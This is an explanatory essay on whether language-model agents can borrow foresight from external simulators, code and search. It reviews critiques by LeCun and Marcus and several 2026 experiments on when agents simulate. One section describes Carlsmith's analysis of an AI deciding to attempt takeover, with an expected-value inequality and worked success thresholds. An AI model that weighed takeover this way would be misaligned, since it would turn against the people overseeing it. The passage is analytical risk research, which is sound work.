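# External simulators, code execution and search tools as substitute world models for language-model agents

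## The objection, and what a tool would have to supply

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A *language-model agent* is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result before choosing the next. Many of its actions are *tool calls*, in which the model writes a request, other software runs, and the output returns to the model. RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* treats code execution as the special case in which the tool is an interpreter that runs a program the model has written. Other tools search the web, fill in spreadsheets, or run physics engines and wargames. Such software can predict the result of an action before anyone takes it, and so might give an agent foresight that the language model lacks.

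A *world model* is anything that predicts what would follow from a possible action in a given situation. The idea predates the field of artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine reports that in the 1940s the psychologist Kenneth Craik saw the power to "parallel or model external events" as basic to both brains and calculating machines. Programmers later wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a system of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a table by consulting a small internal model of them. The method did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on it, remarking that "the world is its own best model". A robot that follows Brooks's approach acts, looks at what happened and corrects itself.

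That works when mistakes do little harm. The dispute is about plans where mistakes do serious harm. For these, the planner needs *counterfactual simulation*, which means predicting the outcomes of actions not yet taken, including actions no one has ever taken, in order to choose between them. Below, *simulator* means a world model that exists as separate software, outside the language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

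### The argument in four steps

The counterfactual-simulation objection runs as follows.

1. An unprecedented, high-stakes plan leaves its maker nothing to copy, because no one has done it before, and no chance to rehearse, because a failed attempt costs too much.
2. Whoever makes such a plan must therefore choose it by predicting what the available actions would bring about.
3. Language-model agents do not choose actions by predicting outcomes. They map situations to actions by habits learned in training.
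4. So language-model agents cannot make such plans, and cannot carry them out except by luck.

The parts of this argument come from writers with different purposes, some of whom would reject the conclusion. No single author sets out the argument in this form.

The ban on rehearsal appears most clearly in work on dangerous capabilities. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, defines long-horizon planning as making and adapting long, multi-step plans across several domains "without recourse to trial and error". He argues that this requires the ability to predict the future and how possible actions would affect it, in novel domains as well as familiar ones. He takes the concept from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), where the definition is weaker and says only that the planning should generalise to novel settings and should not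 "rely heavily on trial and error". Someone planning a cyberattack can practise the break-in on a copy of the target's software but can't rehearse the government's response. Under the weaker definition, the planner may test whatever can be tested and predict only the rest, so the objection applies to less of the plan.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), is the most careful source on the need to choose by predicted outcomes. Carlsmith takes the extreme case of an AI system trying to take over the world, and stipulates that a system counts as trying only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. He gives several prerequisites. The system must be able to search over plans, compare them by some criterion and carry out the one it selects. Its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that process,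 it must stick to the plan for long enough, and the plans it considers must include a takeover plan. Its goals must concern outcomes in the world, over a span long enough for it to win power and use it. Its incentives, taken together, must favour the attempt. Nearly all of these prerequisites involve prediction, though Carlsmith does not conclude that language models lack it.

Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, made the claim about habit. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that, in a lecture on April 1, 2026, he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. He also said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. His slides for the lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), contrast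 two ways of building an agent. In action prediction, where he places agents built on language models, the agent maps states directly to actions and has no means of imagining their effects. In planning, the agent uses a world model to predict consequences and searches for actions that accomplish the task. LeCun told an interviewer that predicting consequences is "the only way" to make an agent reliable (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*).

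The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reaches a similar verdict from a different definition in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025). He defines a world model as a persistent, updatable record of the things in some part of the world, like the board inside a chess program. He argues that language models extract correlations between bits of text and build no such record. In his main example, chess, ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, but then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of 2025, also played illegal moves, once within four moves of the start. Openings went better, as one would expect of a system that relies on recorded games, since the same few openings recur in thousands of them and most middle-game positions occur in none.

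Marcus's conclusion that everything these models do is mimicry is too strong. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist, reported in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, and the model could not have imitated a solution that did not yet exist. The general question is still in dispute. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that predicting text well enough amounts to learning a model of the world with the view of researchers who attribute the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from training data. Success in mathematics does not settle the question for plans, however, because a solver can abandon a wrong line of proof without harm and try another, and step 1 of the objection rules this out for an agent carrying out a plan.

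A narrower version of the habit premise is easier to defend. In a later essay, Carlsmith observes that a language model asked for a business plan may write a decent one without choosing its words by predicting their effects, so the ability to plan doesn't imply that planning drives behaviour. He still thinks existing agents already meet several of his prerequisites, including planning-driven behaviour, "at least in weak forms". The narrower premise is about how much of an agent's behaviour depends on prediction and how good its predictions are, both of which experiments can measure.

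LeCun comes closest to drawing the conclusion. According to The Decoder, he argued in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. Yet at Brown University he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". The two remarks are compatible because they concern different dangers. Planned harm requires foresight, but an agent can wipe a company's records because deletion was the habitual next step, and may well do so for lack of foresight. The objection therefore applies to planned harm and is no reason to worry less about accidents.

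### Planning as a formula

Decision theory has a standard way of writing down what a planner does. In situation s, choose the action a that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σₒ P(o | s, do a) × V(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | s, do a) is the probability of outcome o if the planner takes action a in situation s, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. For a plan of several steps, a stands for the whole sequence of actions.

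Suppose an agent runs a reservoir and a storm larger than any on record is coming. It can hold the water or release some now. Releasing loses 40 units of supply for certain. Holding gains 20 units if the dam isn't overtopped and loses 1,000 if it is. If the chance of overtopping is 10 per cent, holding is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82, and the agent should release. At 2 per cent, holding is worth −0.4 and is the better choice. The two options are equal at just under 6 per cent. The decision therefore depends on the probability of overtopping, but no operator has seen such a storm at this dam, so neither habit nor the record gives that probability directly.

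The formula has separable parts, and outside software can take over some of them.

| Part of the formula | In the reservoir case | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The situation, s | Water level, forecast, condition of the gates | The agent, using whatever readings it can fetch |
| The list of actions | Hold or release | The agent; a tool where fixed rules define the options |
| The probabilities | Chance of overtopping under each action | A simulator |
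| The maximising | Finding the action with the highest total | A planner, an algorithm that tries many action sequences in a simulator |
| The values, V(o) | 1,000 units lost if the dam overtops | The agent, or the people who set its goal |

LeCun's slides show how the middle of the table works for longer plans. The world model predicts a second state from the present state and a first action, then predicts a third from that second state and another action, and continues until the sequence ends. Each imagined run is a *rollout*. The planner scores the final state against the task, adds penalties wherever a state breaks a safety constraint, and looks for the sequence with the best score. Software can repeat this process many times, which is useful because ten possible actions at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences, far more than a language model could write out one by one.

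The agent still has to describe the current state and list the options, and a mistake in either can ruin the result. If the agent misreports the water level, even an accurate simulator will give the wrong prediction for the reservoir. If the best option is to open one gate halfway and the agent never lists it, maximising over the listed options won't find it. Carlsmith gives a human example of the second mistake, a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though he would benefit by his own standards.

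In a game, the rules fix the options and a tool can list them. *ChessBench* (2026) found that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8 to 73 per cent. The report calls for some caution because its named author is Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Choosing only from the list would have prevented illegal moves, yet more than a quarter of the moves were still illegal. A model can therefore have a tool's output and still fail to act on it.

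Values also interact with probabilities in ways that bear on high-stakes plans in particular. Carlsmith breaks the decision to attempt a takeover into five quantities: how good the best harmless alternative is (S), how much the agent values the world after success (A), how much it dislikes what it must do on the way (I), how much it dislikes a failed attempt (F), and the probability of success (p). He gives no equation, but on his assumption that the agent reasons roughly by expected value, the attempt makes sense when

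p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

or equivalently, so long as A − I + F is positive, when p exceeds (S + F) / (A − I + F). Put in A = 100, I = 20, S = 30 and F = 100, and the agent needs a 72 per cent chance of success. With no aversion to failure it needs 37.5 per cent. The only forecast among the five quantities is p, and an agent that cannot tell 40 per cent from 80 has no rational basis for the decision. If success is almost certain, F hardly matters and a crude estimate will do, which is the case that, in Carlsmith's view, the classic arguments about AI takeover assume. Foresight matters most to an agent that might well fail.

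### Why "do a" is in the formula

Much of the objection depends on the difference between P(o | a) and P(o | do a). P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o among the cases in which someone took action a. P(o | do a) is the probability of o if the planner intervenes to take a, whatever would otherwise have happened. For example, a falling barometer needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

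Records of past decisions can badly mislead a planner on this point. Suppose reservoirs like the one above faced 100 large storms and 100 small ones. The operators, who could see the forecasts, released water before 90 of the large storms and only 10 of the small ones. Small storms never flooded the valley. Large storms flooded it 30 per cent of the time after a release and 60 per cent of the time without one. Releasing water therefore halves the risk. Always releasing would give floods in 15 per cent of all these storms, and always holding would give floods in 30 per cent. But the records show floods in 27 of the 100 cases with a release and 6 of the 100 without, so a planner predicting from that correlation would conclude that releasing water causes floods.

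LeCun's slides define a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the result. Critics often say that machine-learning systems have only correlations. *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a forum essay, calls this partly true. It argues that language models contain usable models of many subjects, but that these are a collection of fragments, which the language models switch between without notice. Such a system may give the right causal answer about a reservoir in one conversation and the correlational one in the next.

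A simulator built from the mechanics of the thing it represents avoids this mistake because it computes forward from the action. If the gate is set to open, the program calculates how much water leaves, and operators' past reasons for opening gates do not affect the result. But a program fitted to the 200 storms without regard to their size would repeat the mistake. A web search is an even weaker source of P(o | do a), since it returns accounts of what other people did and what happened next, and no such accounts exist for an unprecedented action. Marcus calls web search a "partial but only partial workaround" for the missing models. It can find facts for a simulator to use, such as the height of the dam.

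### The tool reply

One reply to the objection is that even if language models act on habit, agents may still have foresight, because we should judge an agent together with its tools. An engineer who cannot calculate a bridge's stresses in her head can still foresee whether it will stand if she has the right software and knows how to use it.

The critics' own writings give this reply some support. In LeCun's diagram of a planning agent, the world model is one component among several and doesn't have to be inside a language model's weights. He would not accept an ordinary simulator as that component, however, because he regards detailed simulators as the wrong kind of world model. Marcus counts physics engines and chess programs among the systems that do have world models, and an agent can call either. By April 2026 he had gone further, praising Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent,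 for being more than a language model. When such a system calls code, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, it is "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work".

Writers on risk count tools in the same way. Carlsmith applies his prerequisites to the whole of an agent built from separate AI parts, although he stops calling it an AI agent if significant parts are human. Shevlane and colleagues note that people or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks, and they recommend evaluating the model again before launch when wider access to tools could increase the risk. A safety case based on tests of the language model alone would miss whatever the tools add.

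The difficulty is that somebody has to supply the tool. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack between pegs without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A system that joined a neural network to a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the best of the models that went directly from images and instructions to robot movements. On an unfamiliar four-block version, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and the direct models failed altogether. This is good evidence that adding a planner helps with unfamiliar problems, but poor evidence that an agent can equip itself. As Marcus points out, the researchers had built the system for this purpose, and nobody will have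 built one for an unprecedented plan.

Borrowing foresight thus involves five jobs, and the reply needs the agent to manage all of them.

1. Decide to simulate. The agent has to notice that habit is a bad guide to the case in front of it and that a prediction is worth the time.
2. Obtain a simulator, by finding one or writing one, at a suitable level of detail. The forum essay on incoherent models makes the point with restaurants: in principle one could choose where to eat by simulating the city at the level of quantum physics, but reading the reviews works better.
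3. Search the simulator for a plan, over a list of actions that includes the good ones.
4. Check the simulator, above all for actions that no one has tried, where there is no record to compare it with.
5. Act on the result, which includes reading it correctly and letting it overrule habit.

Weakness at any one of these five jobs undermines the others. An agent that did each job correctly nine times in ten, with independent failures, would succeed at all five only 59 per cent of the time.

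An experiment supports the reply to the extent that it rules out other explanations for the agent's success. It should compare the same agent with and without access to simulation, on a task whose successful actions are absent from the training data. The agent should get only one attempt at the real task and should have to find or write the simulator itself. It would also help to alter the simulator's forecasts secretly. If the agent's choices stay the same, it was acting on habit rather than using the simulation.

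The reply would be weakened if agents' success disappeared when people stopped supplying the simulator, if forecasts held for familiar actions but failed for new ones, or if agents had a good world model available and did not use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports something close to the last. Some of the agents it tested called the simulation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, agents misused the predicted rollouts about 15 per cent of the time, and having simulation available, or being forced to use it, sometimes lowered performance by up to 5 per cent. The experimenters had provided the world model, so a failure to obtain one cannot explain these results. The study attributes them mainly to difficulty in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the predictions and using them in later reasoning.

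## Deciding when to simulate and using the answer

At every step, an agent with a simulator can act immediately or first simulate what an action would do. Simulating takes time and sometimes money, so it makes sense only when the result might change what the agent does next.

The reservoir example illustrates this with numbers. Releasing water is worth −40 and holding it is worth 20 − 1,020p, where p is the chance of overtopping. Suppose the agent thinks p is equally likely to be 2 or 10 per cent. Without a forecast, holding is worth −41.2 on average, so the agent releases and loses 40. With an accurate simulator, it would learn which probability is right, then hold at 2 per cent (−0.4) and release at 10 per cent (−40), for an average of −20.2. The simulation is therefore worth 19.8 units, and the agent should run it if doing so would reduce the payoff by less than that. If p were either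 30 or 50 per cent, the agent would release in both cases, and the simulation would be worth nothing.

An agent underuses its simulator when it skips a simulation that would have improved its decision enough to be worth running, and overuses it when it runs simulations that can't improve the decision.

### An experiment with an exact copy of the environment

Cheng Qian and colleagues built an experiment around this choice in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026). The agent is a language model that can also read images. At each turn, it looks at the record of what it has done and seen so far, then picks an action and whether to try it in the real environment or the simulator. The result is added to the record either way, but a simulated result is only a prediction and leaves the real environment unchanged. The loop ends when the agent reaches its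 goal or has used 15 turns.

The four agent tasks all ran in software. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. In Navigation it looks for an object in a virtual house, in PrimitiveSkill it moves objects with a robot arm, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto marked squares. For these tasks the simulator was a clone of the environment in its current state. The experimenters ran the proposed action in the clone and returned up to three images of the result. The forecasts were therefore accurate, so simulator error cannot explain the agents' failures.

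The team also used four sets of questions about images (3DSRBench, MMSI Bench, SAT and Spatial-MM Object). The simulator for these was Wan2.1, a video model that generated the scenes the agent described, sometimes with visual faults.

The tests ran nine models from 2024 and 2025 in three modes, with the simulator hidden, optional or compulsory. The table gives success rates on the agent tasks, in per cent, in that order. The second column gives the share of optional-mode episodes in which the model called the simulator at least once.

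| Model | Used it | FrozenLake | Navigation | PrimitiveSkill | Sokoban | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 36 / 39 / 6 | 26 / 24 / 5 | 32 / 22 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 27 / 22 / 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 58 / 58 / 58 | 35 / 31 / 21 | 51 / 46 / 40 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 40 / 36 / 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 86 / 89 / 67 | 66 / 63 / 21 | 11 / 19 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 2 | 41 / 43 / 16 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 77 / 89 / 91 | 74 / 71 / 58 | 19 / 20 / 9 | 6 / 14 / 6 | 47 / 48 / 38 |
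| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 70 / 66 / 64 | 31 / 20 / 12 | 40 / 32 / 31 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 35 / 27 / 23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66 | 59 / 55 / 50 | 55 / 54 / 36 | 32 / 24 / 18 | 2 / 3 / 0 | 42 / 38 / 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 36 / 45 / 25 | 26 / 26 / 12 | 13 / 12 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 20 / 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 59 / 58 / 39 | 36 / 32 / 25 | 49 / 39 / 24 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 40 / 34 / 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 61 / 45 / 53 | 38 / 37 / 27 | 41 / 32 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 37 / 33 / 24 |

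Optional access to simulation lowered the average scores of six of the nine models, left one unchanged, and raised only the two GPT-5 models, by one or two points. The abstract reports losses of up to 5 per cent, but Llama 4 Maverick lost 8 points. Requiring simulation hurt all nine models, and GPT-5-mini fell from 41 to 16 per cent.

Average simulator use was below 1 per cent only on the image questions, where GPT-5 never called the simulator and GPT-4o called it on 0.2 per cent of questions. Rarely calling it may have been the right choice, because when Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory on those questions, no model's average accuracy rose and one model's fell by 4 points.

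### How much of the loss comes from simulating

The small differences between the hidden and optional modes are weak evidence. GPT-5 never called the simulator on the image questions, but between the two modes its 3DSRBench answers changed from wrong to right on 6.9 per cent of questions and from right to wrong on 6.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in 0.3 per cent of Navigation episodes, yet the outcome changed in 31 per cent. Simulation can't have caused these changes. They must come from the longer prompt that described the tool or from chance, since each model attempted each case only once per mode. The same doubt applies to the GPT-5 exception. The published rates imply 684 episodes per model, so GPT-5's one-point gain is about six episodes.

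The losses under compulsory simulation are too large to dismiss in this way, but the turn limit probably explains part of them. In the experiment's pseudocode, a simulation uses up a turn, like a real action. When GPT-4o-mini was forced to simulate, it averaged 13.9 simulator calls in Navigation episodes that lasted 14.7 turns on average, which left less than one turn for moving. Its success rate fell from 26 to 5 per cent. The model over-used the simulator, mostly because the rules of the mode required it to.

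Forecasts are also more useful in some tasks than in others. An agent that turns the wrong way in Navigation can turn back, and a real turn takes no more effort than a simulated one, so there is little reason to simulate. In FrozenLake a hole ends the episode, and in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner stays there. GPT-5's clearest gains came in these two tasks, as would be expected if simulation helps most where mistakes are permanent. But GPT-5 called the simulator most often in Navigation, where it had little reason to, doing so in 34 per cent of episodes, against 20 per cent in FrozenLake and 14 per cent in Sokoban.

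Qian and colleagues also found that episodes with more simulator calls were less likely to succeed. They take repeated calls as a sign of confusion, which is plausible, but the figure is confounded, like the flood records in the reservoir example. Agents probably simulate more when the case is hard, and hard cases fail more often. *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trained system that called a world model on 42.5 per cent of examples. The system was less accurate on cases with repeated attempts, and those cases were harder.

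The instructions described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", although on the agent tasks it was an exact copy. An agent that discounted an accurate forecast was therefore partly following its instructions.

### How agents misuse a forecast

To find out how agents misused forecasts, the team examined 60 cases by hand, drew up categories of success and failure, and had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched the human one in 82 per cent of the same 60 cases. Each label is based on comparing one run that used the simulator with one that didn't, so chance variation could again be mistaken for an effect of simulation. The categories are more useful for describing what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does.

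Some errors arose because the agents tended to form a single guess and ask the simulator to confirm it. Suppose an agent wrongly predicts that a chair would appear on the left from across the room. It asks the video generator for a view with the chair on the left, gets a convincing image of one, and becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival guesses and keeping the one that best fits the evidence.

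Other agents misread the outcome. On the image questions, a vague request often produced an ambiguous scene. For example, an agent that asks for "the view after turning" without saying which way may get a picture of the wrong side of the room and base its answer on it. An exact simulator removes the ambiguity in the scene, but the agent still has to work out from an image where the robot arm or the box ended up.

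Finally, an agent can get a correct forecast but fail to use it in its decision. In the most common pattern in the agent tasks, the agent repeatedly simulated a route and revised its plan without making progress. In other cases, agents set aside the simulator's output and grew more confident in a mistaken first belief.

### Prompting for foresight inside the model

An agent can also predict consequences in its own text, without calling a tool. Lu, Zhang and Zhang tested this in *SIMMER* (June 2026) on plans for 100 cooking tasks. They graded each finished plan by running it through a simulated kitchen that has 77 kinds of action and 262 objects and tracks details such as which surfaces have touched raw meat. In the main experiment, the models couldn't consult the kitchen while planning.

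The test was designed to catch *latent failures*, mistakes that don't stop the plan when they happen but spoil the result later. If a cook slices raw chicken on a board and then chops salad on the same board, every step succeeds but the meal is unsafe. Many such failures can't be undone, so they represent high-stakes planning better than a wrong turn in a virtual house does.

The foresight prompt told the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for hazards, and revise the action if it found any. With this prompt, the share of GPT-5.4's plans that contained a latent failure fell from 56 to 17 per cent, and the share with no errors of any kind rose from 13 to 54 per cent. The paper's headline figure, a 72 per cent cut in latent failures, comes from Claude Opus 4.6, whose average number of latent failures per plan fell from 1.06 to 0.30. The share of its plans with at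 least one latent failure fell less, from 29 to 20 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and the open models DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 27B and Llama 3.3 70B improved less, and Llama still produced no error-free plans.

Lu and colleagues then tested the parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. When the model only tracked the state of the kitchen, immediate failures, such as reaching for an egg with full hands, fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.69, but latent failures did not fall (1.11 before, 1.13 after). When it only checked for hazards, latent failures halved to 0.55, and with both parts they fell to 0.34. Predicting that the board will carry bacteria helps little unless the model also checks whether the bacteria are a hazard. A simpler method, in which the models wrote a plan and then reviewed it once against a checklist that included food and appliance safety, did about as well on latent failures. They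 remained in 14 per cent of GPT-5.4's plans and 16 per cent of Claude's, slightly fewer than with foresight.

This limits how useful the result is for the tool reply. A prompt can direct the model to look for kitchen hazards because cooks already know them, but nobody has a comparable list of hazards for a plan without precedent.

The same experiment supports the objection's claim that trial and error is not enough. GPT-5.4 also worked as Brooks's robots did, in a loop that reported the state of the kitchen after each action. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback revealed only mistakes with immediate effects, and the extra actions GPT-5.4 took to repair them created new hazards.

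### Training the habit

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (May 2026) trained models to decide when to look ahead. They built versions of their system on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. At each turn, the model decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. A plan alternates proposed actions with predicted states. The language model writes both, so the simulation happens inside it. The system uses a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter for facts and calculations.

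The larger version averaged 71.3 per cent on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research, compared with 73.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter model with the same tools. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, made the system's plans 22.8 per cent longer but increased how often it planned by only 2 percentage points. The system was already planning on about 84 per cent of turns, so the training did little to make it more selective about when to plan.

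It is also unclear whether prediction produced the good scores. When Deng and colleagues replaced the structured plans with ordinary text, accuracy before reinforcement learning fell from 66.6 to 65.2 per cent, a difference about the size of the sampling error for 990 runs. Removing the free-form reasoning lowered accuracy to 46.8 per cent. They did not measure how often the predicted states occurred.

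That measurement matters, because a model can learn to write forecasts without learning to forecast. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found this when they fine-tuned a small model, with 2 billion parameters, on transcripts that contained look-ahead. It produced plausible passages about the future with little predictive content. Their remedy was to add summaries of what happened next to an earlier stage of training, and later to reward forecasts that came true. If the model gives its plan a probability q of success, and I is 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of the reward is

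I − (q − I)²

A failed plan scores −0.81 if the model had rated it at 90 per cent, and −0.01 if the model had rated it at 10 per cent. The full method beat other ways of training the same model on search and mathematics. Here too, the simulation happens inside the model.

The closest training counterpart to Qian's experiment is *WM-R1* (Han and Qian, August 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-VL models to operate phones and to call an external simulator in the middle of their reasoning. The simulator is a separate neural network that writes code for the next phone screen, and a browser then renders that code. In one example, the agent simulates a tap on a search bar, sees that nothing changes, moves the tap to the left, and acts only once the simulated bar responds.

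On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 22.4 per cent of the time. Giving it the simulator without training raised this to 28.7 per cent, and training raised it to 39.8 per cent. During training, simulator calls fell from about 4.2 per run to 1.8. Han and Qian conclude that the agent learned to save simulation for uncertain or critical steps. But the fall in calls is not independent evidence of judgement, because one part of the reward, with a small weight in the total, favoured fewer calls in successful runs and more calls in failed ones. If the average run makes four calls, a successful run scores 0.75 on this part with two calls and 0.25 with six, while a failed run scores −0.55 with two calls and −0.1 with six.

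The agent was also trained inside the simulator, so it got better at operating phones as well as at consulting forecasts, and the first skill produced most of the improvement. A variant that acted without intermediate reasoning, and so without previewing its actions, still reached 34.6 per cent. Reasoning and simulator calls together therefore account for about 5 of the 17 points gained.

### A lasting limit or a training gap

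The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats deciding when to simulate and using the answer as the central open challenges for this kind of tool. Models' reluctance to simulate seems to reflect a gap in training and prompting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B called the simulator 0.17 times per episode in Qian's agent tasks, but about four times per run at the start of Han and Qian's training, where the prompt invited it to simulate while reasoning. The tasks differed, but a fixed reluctance would not produce such a contrast. Llama 4 Maverick also simulated in almost every episode without special training.

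It is less certain that training can teach agents to use the answers well. The best direct evidence is the 5-point gain on phone tasks, which includes the effect of ordinary reasoning. Both tool-use experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier. *SIMMER* tested the newest models in this group of studies, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but they had no simulator to call in the foresight test. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models at the end of 2026 would perform.

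Developers can also decide when to simulate instead of leaving that decision to the agent. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) has the planner try out tool calls in a world model and revise its plan before executing anything, and *ParallelWorld* (2026) builds several simulated futures before each action. *World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a fixed routine in which OpenAI's o3 proposed several actions, a simulator predicted the result of each, and o3 chose the action whose predicted result was closest to the goal. Qian's compulsory mode also required a simulation before each action, but it did not require the agent to compare alternatives.

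With PAN, a simulator made by the same team, the routine succeeded in four more of 15 household scenarios than o3 alone, and in eleven more of 47 tabletop tasks. These tests are small, and the team was evaluating its own simulator. With V-JEPA 2, a simulator from Meta, the routine succeeded in one fewer household scenario than o3 alone. With the software controlling when to simulate and what to compare, the result depends heavily on the simulator.

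## Using a ready-made physics simulator

The quickest way for an agent to get a simulator is to call an existing one. A physics engine is a program that applies laws of motion to whatever objects the user describes. MuJoCo, an engine popular in robotics research, simulates solid bodies, and OpenFOAM simulates moving air and water. The engine computes how the objects move, so the agent only has to describe the case and read the output correctly.

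### One ball and one wrong number

Suppose an agent has to predict where a small ball will land when it rolls off a table 0.8 metres high at 2 metres per second. The agent writes a file that lists the objects (floor, table, ball), their parameters (sizes, masses, friction) and the starting conditions (the ball's position and velocity). It then runs the engine with a tool call. The engine advances time in small steps, perhaps 0.005 seconds each, and at every step calculates the forces, updates the velocities and moves the objects.

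The output is a *trace*, a long list of positions and velocities. After 0.2 seconds the ball is 0.40 metres out from the table and 0.60 metres above the floor. After 0.4 seconds it is 0.80 metres out and 0.02 metres up. The agent finds that the ball hits the floor at about 0.404 seconds and answers 0.81 metres. The textbook formula, speed × √(2 × height / gravity), gives the same result.

MuJoCo describes a box by half its length, width and height. An agent that overlooks this and enters 0.8 for the height of a 0.8-metre table gets one 1.6 metres high. The run finishes without an error message, and the ball lands 1.14 metres away, 41 per cent too far. Finer time steps would not fix this, because the engine has correctly simulated a table of the wrong height.

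### From one call to a series of experiments

Early large language models needed this kind of help. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave four models from 2023 and 2024 the drawing code for pulley systems and asked how much each system multiplied the force on the rope. The models were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates followed the number of pulleys most closely, which is a fair rule of thumb but fails when a pulley only redirects the rope. The models also did no better than chance when choosing between a working system and one whose ropes joined up but passed no force to the weight.

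*Mind's Eye* (2022), by Ruibo Liu and colleagues, introduced a system that turns a physics question into simulation code, runs the code in MuJoCo and adds the result to the prompt before the language model answers. They tested it on 39 kinds of question about six simple scenes, such as free fall, friction and collisions. Average accuracy rose by 27.9 percentage points without worked examples in the prompt and by 46 points with them. The system ran MuJoCo once per question, and every question contained the information needed for the simulation.

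*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha et al., 2026) tested seven language models in 105 MuJoCo scenes, with 26 tools for pushing objects, advancing time, taking measurements, and adding or removing bodies. The prompt left out facts that the models had to discover by experiment, such as rolling two spheres to find out which was hollow. Each model attempted the scenes with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns.

Some models did much better with more turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.5 per cent correct with 5 turns to 66.7 per cent with 20, and Kimi K2.5 rose from 27.4 to 56.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 stayed near 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 near 40 at every turn limit. DeepSeek R1 ranged from 42 to 53 per cent, GLM-5 from 38 to 49, and Qwen 3.5 from 25 to 35. Chan and colleagues did not run the models without the engine, so the scores measure how well the models experiment but not how much the engine helps them.

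The models did worst on scenes that involved a single physical concept but in which a later measurement depended on an earlier one, as when a model must tilt a ramp until a block slides. GPT-5.5 solved 37 per cent of these, and the other six models solved between 2 and 25 per cent. In one such scene, DeepSeek R1 never tilted the ramp. It used two of its five turns, then submitted a slope calculated from the objects' starting positions as the friction coefficient.

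Two other failures resemble the error with the table. In one, the question gave a spinning disc's mass as 2 kilograms, but the scene file implied 3.14. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference, took the engine's figure as the "verified value" and answered 19.6 joules instead of 12.5. In the other, someone had entered the friction coefficients wrongly, so the rough block slid 4 metres and the slippery one 0.1. Kimi K2.5 observed that this made no physical sense but still reported that the rough block travels further. Both models accepted forecasts that were plainly wrong, but always doubting the simulator wouldn't work either, because an agent would then reject forecasts that were exactly right, as the agents in Qian's experiment sometimes did.

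The benchmark's marking is also imperfect. One question asked which rope had the higher tension. GLM-5 named the correct rope but lost the point because the answer key listed the weight hanging from it. Chan and colleagues identified 150 failures, about 5 per cent of all runs, that would have passed under looser marking rules.

### Reading the trace

A simulation trace can run to thousands of rows of numbers, and a language model may miss the one event that matters. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) describes software that translates the rows into named events such as "ball collision" or "cushion rebound". A person or a language model supplies a dozen event names for each game. An evolutionary search then generates and improves small programs that detect the events, favouring programs that give similar descriptions to similar runs.

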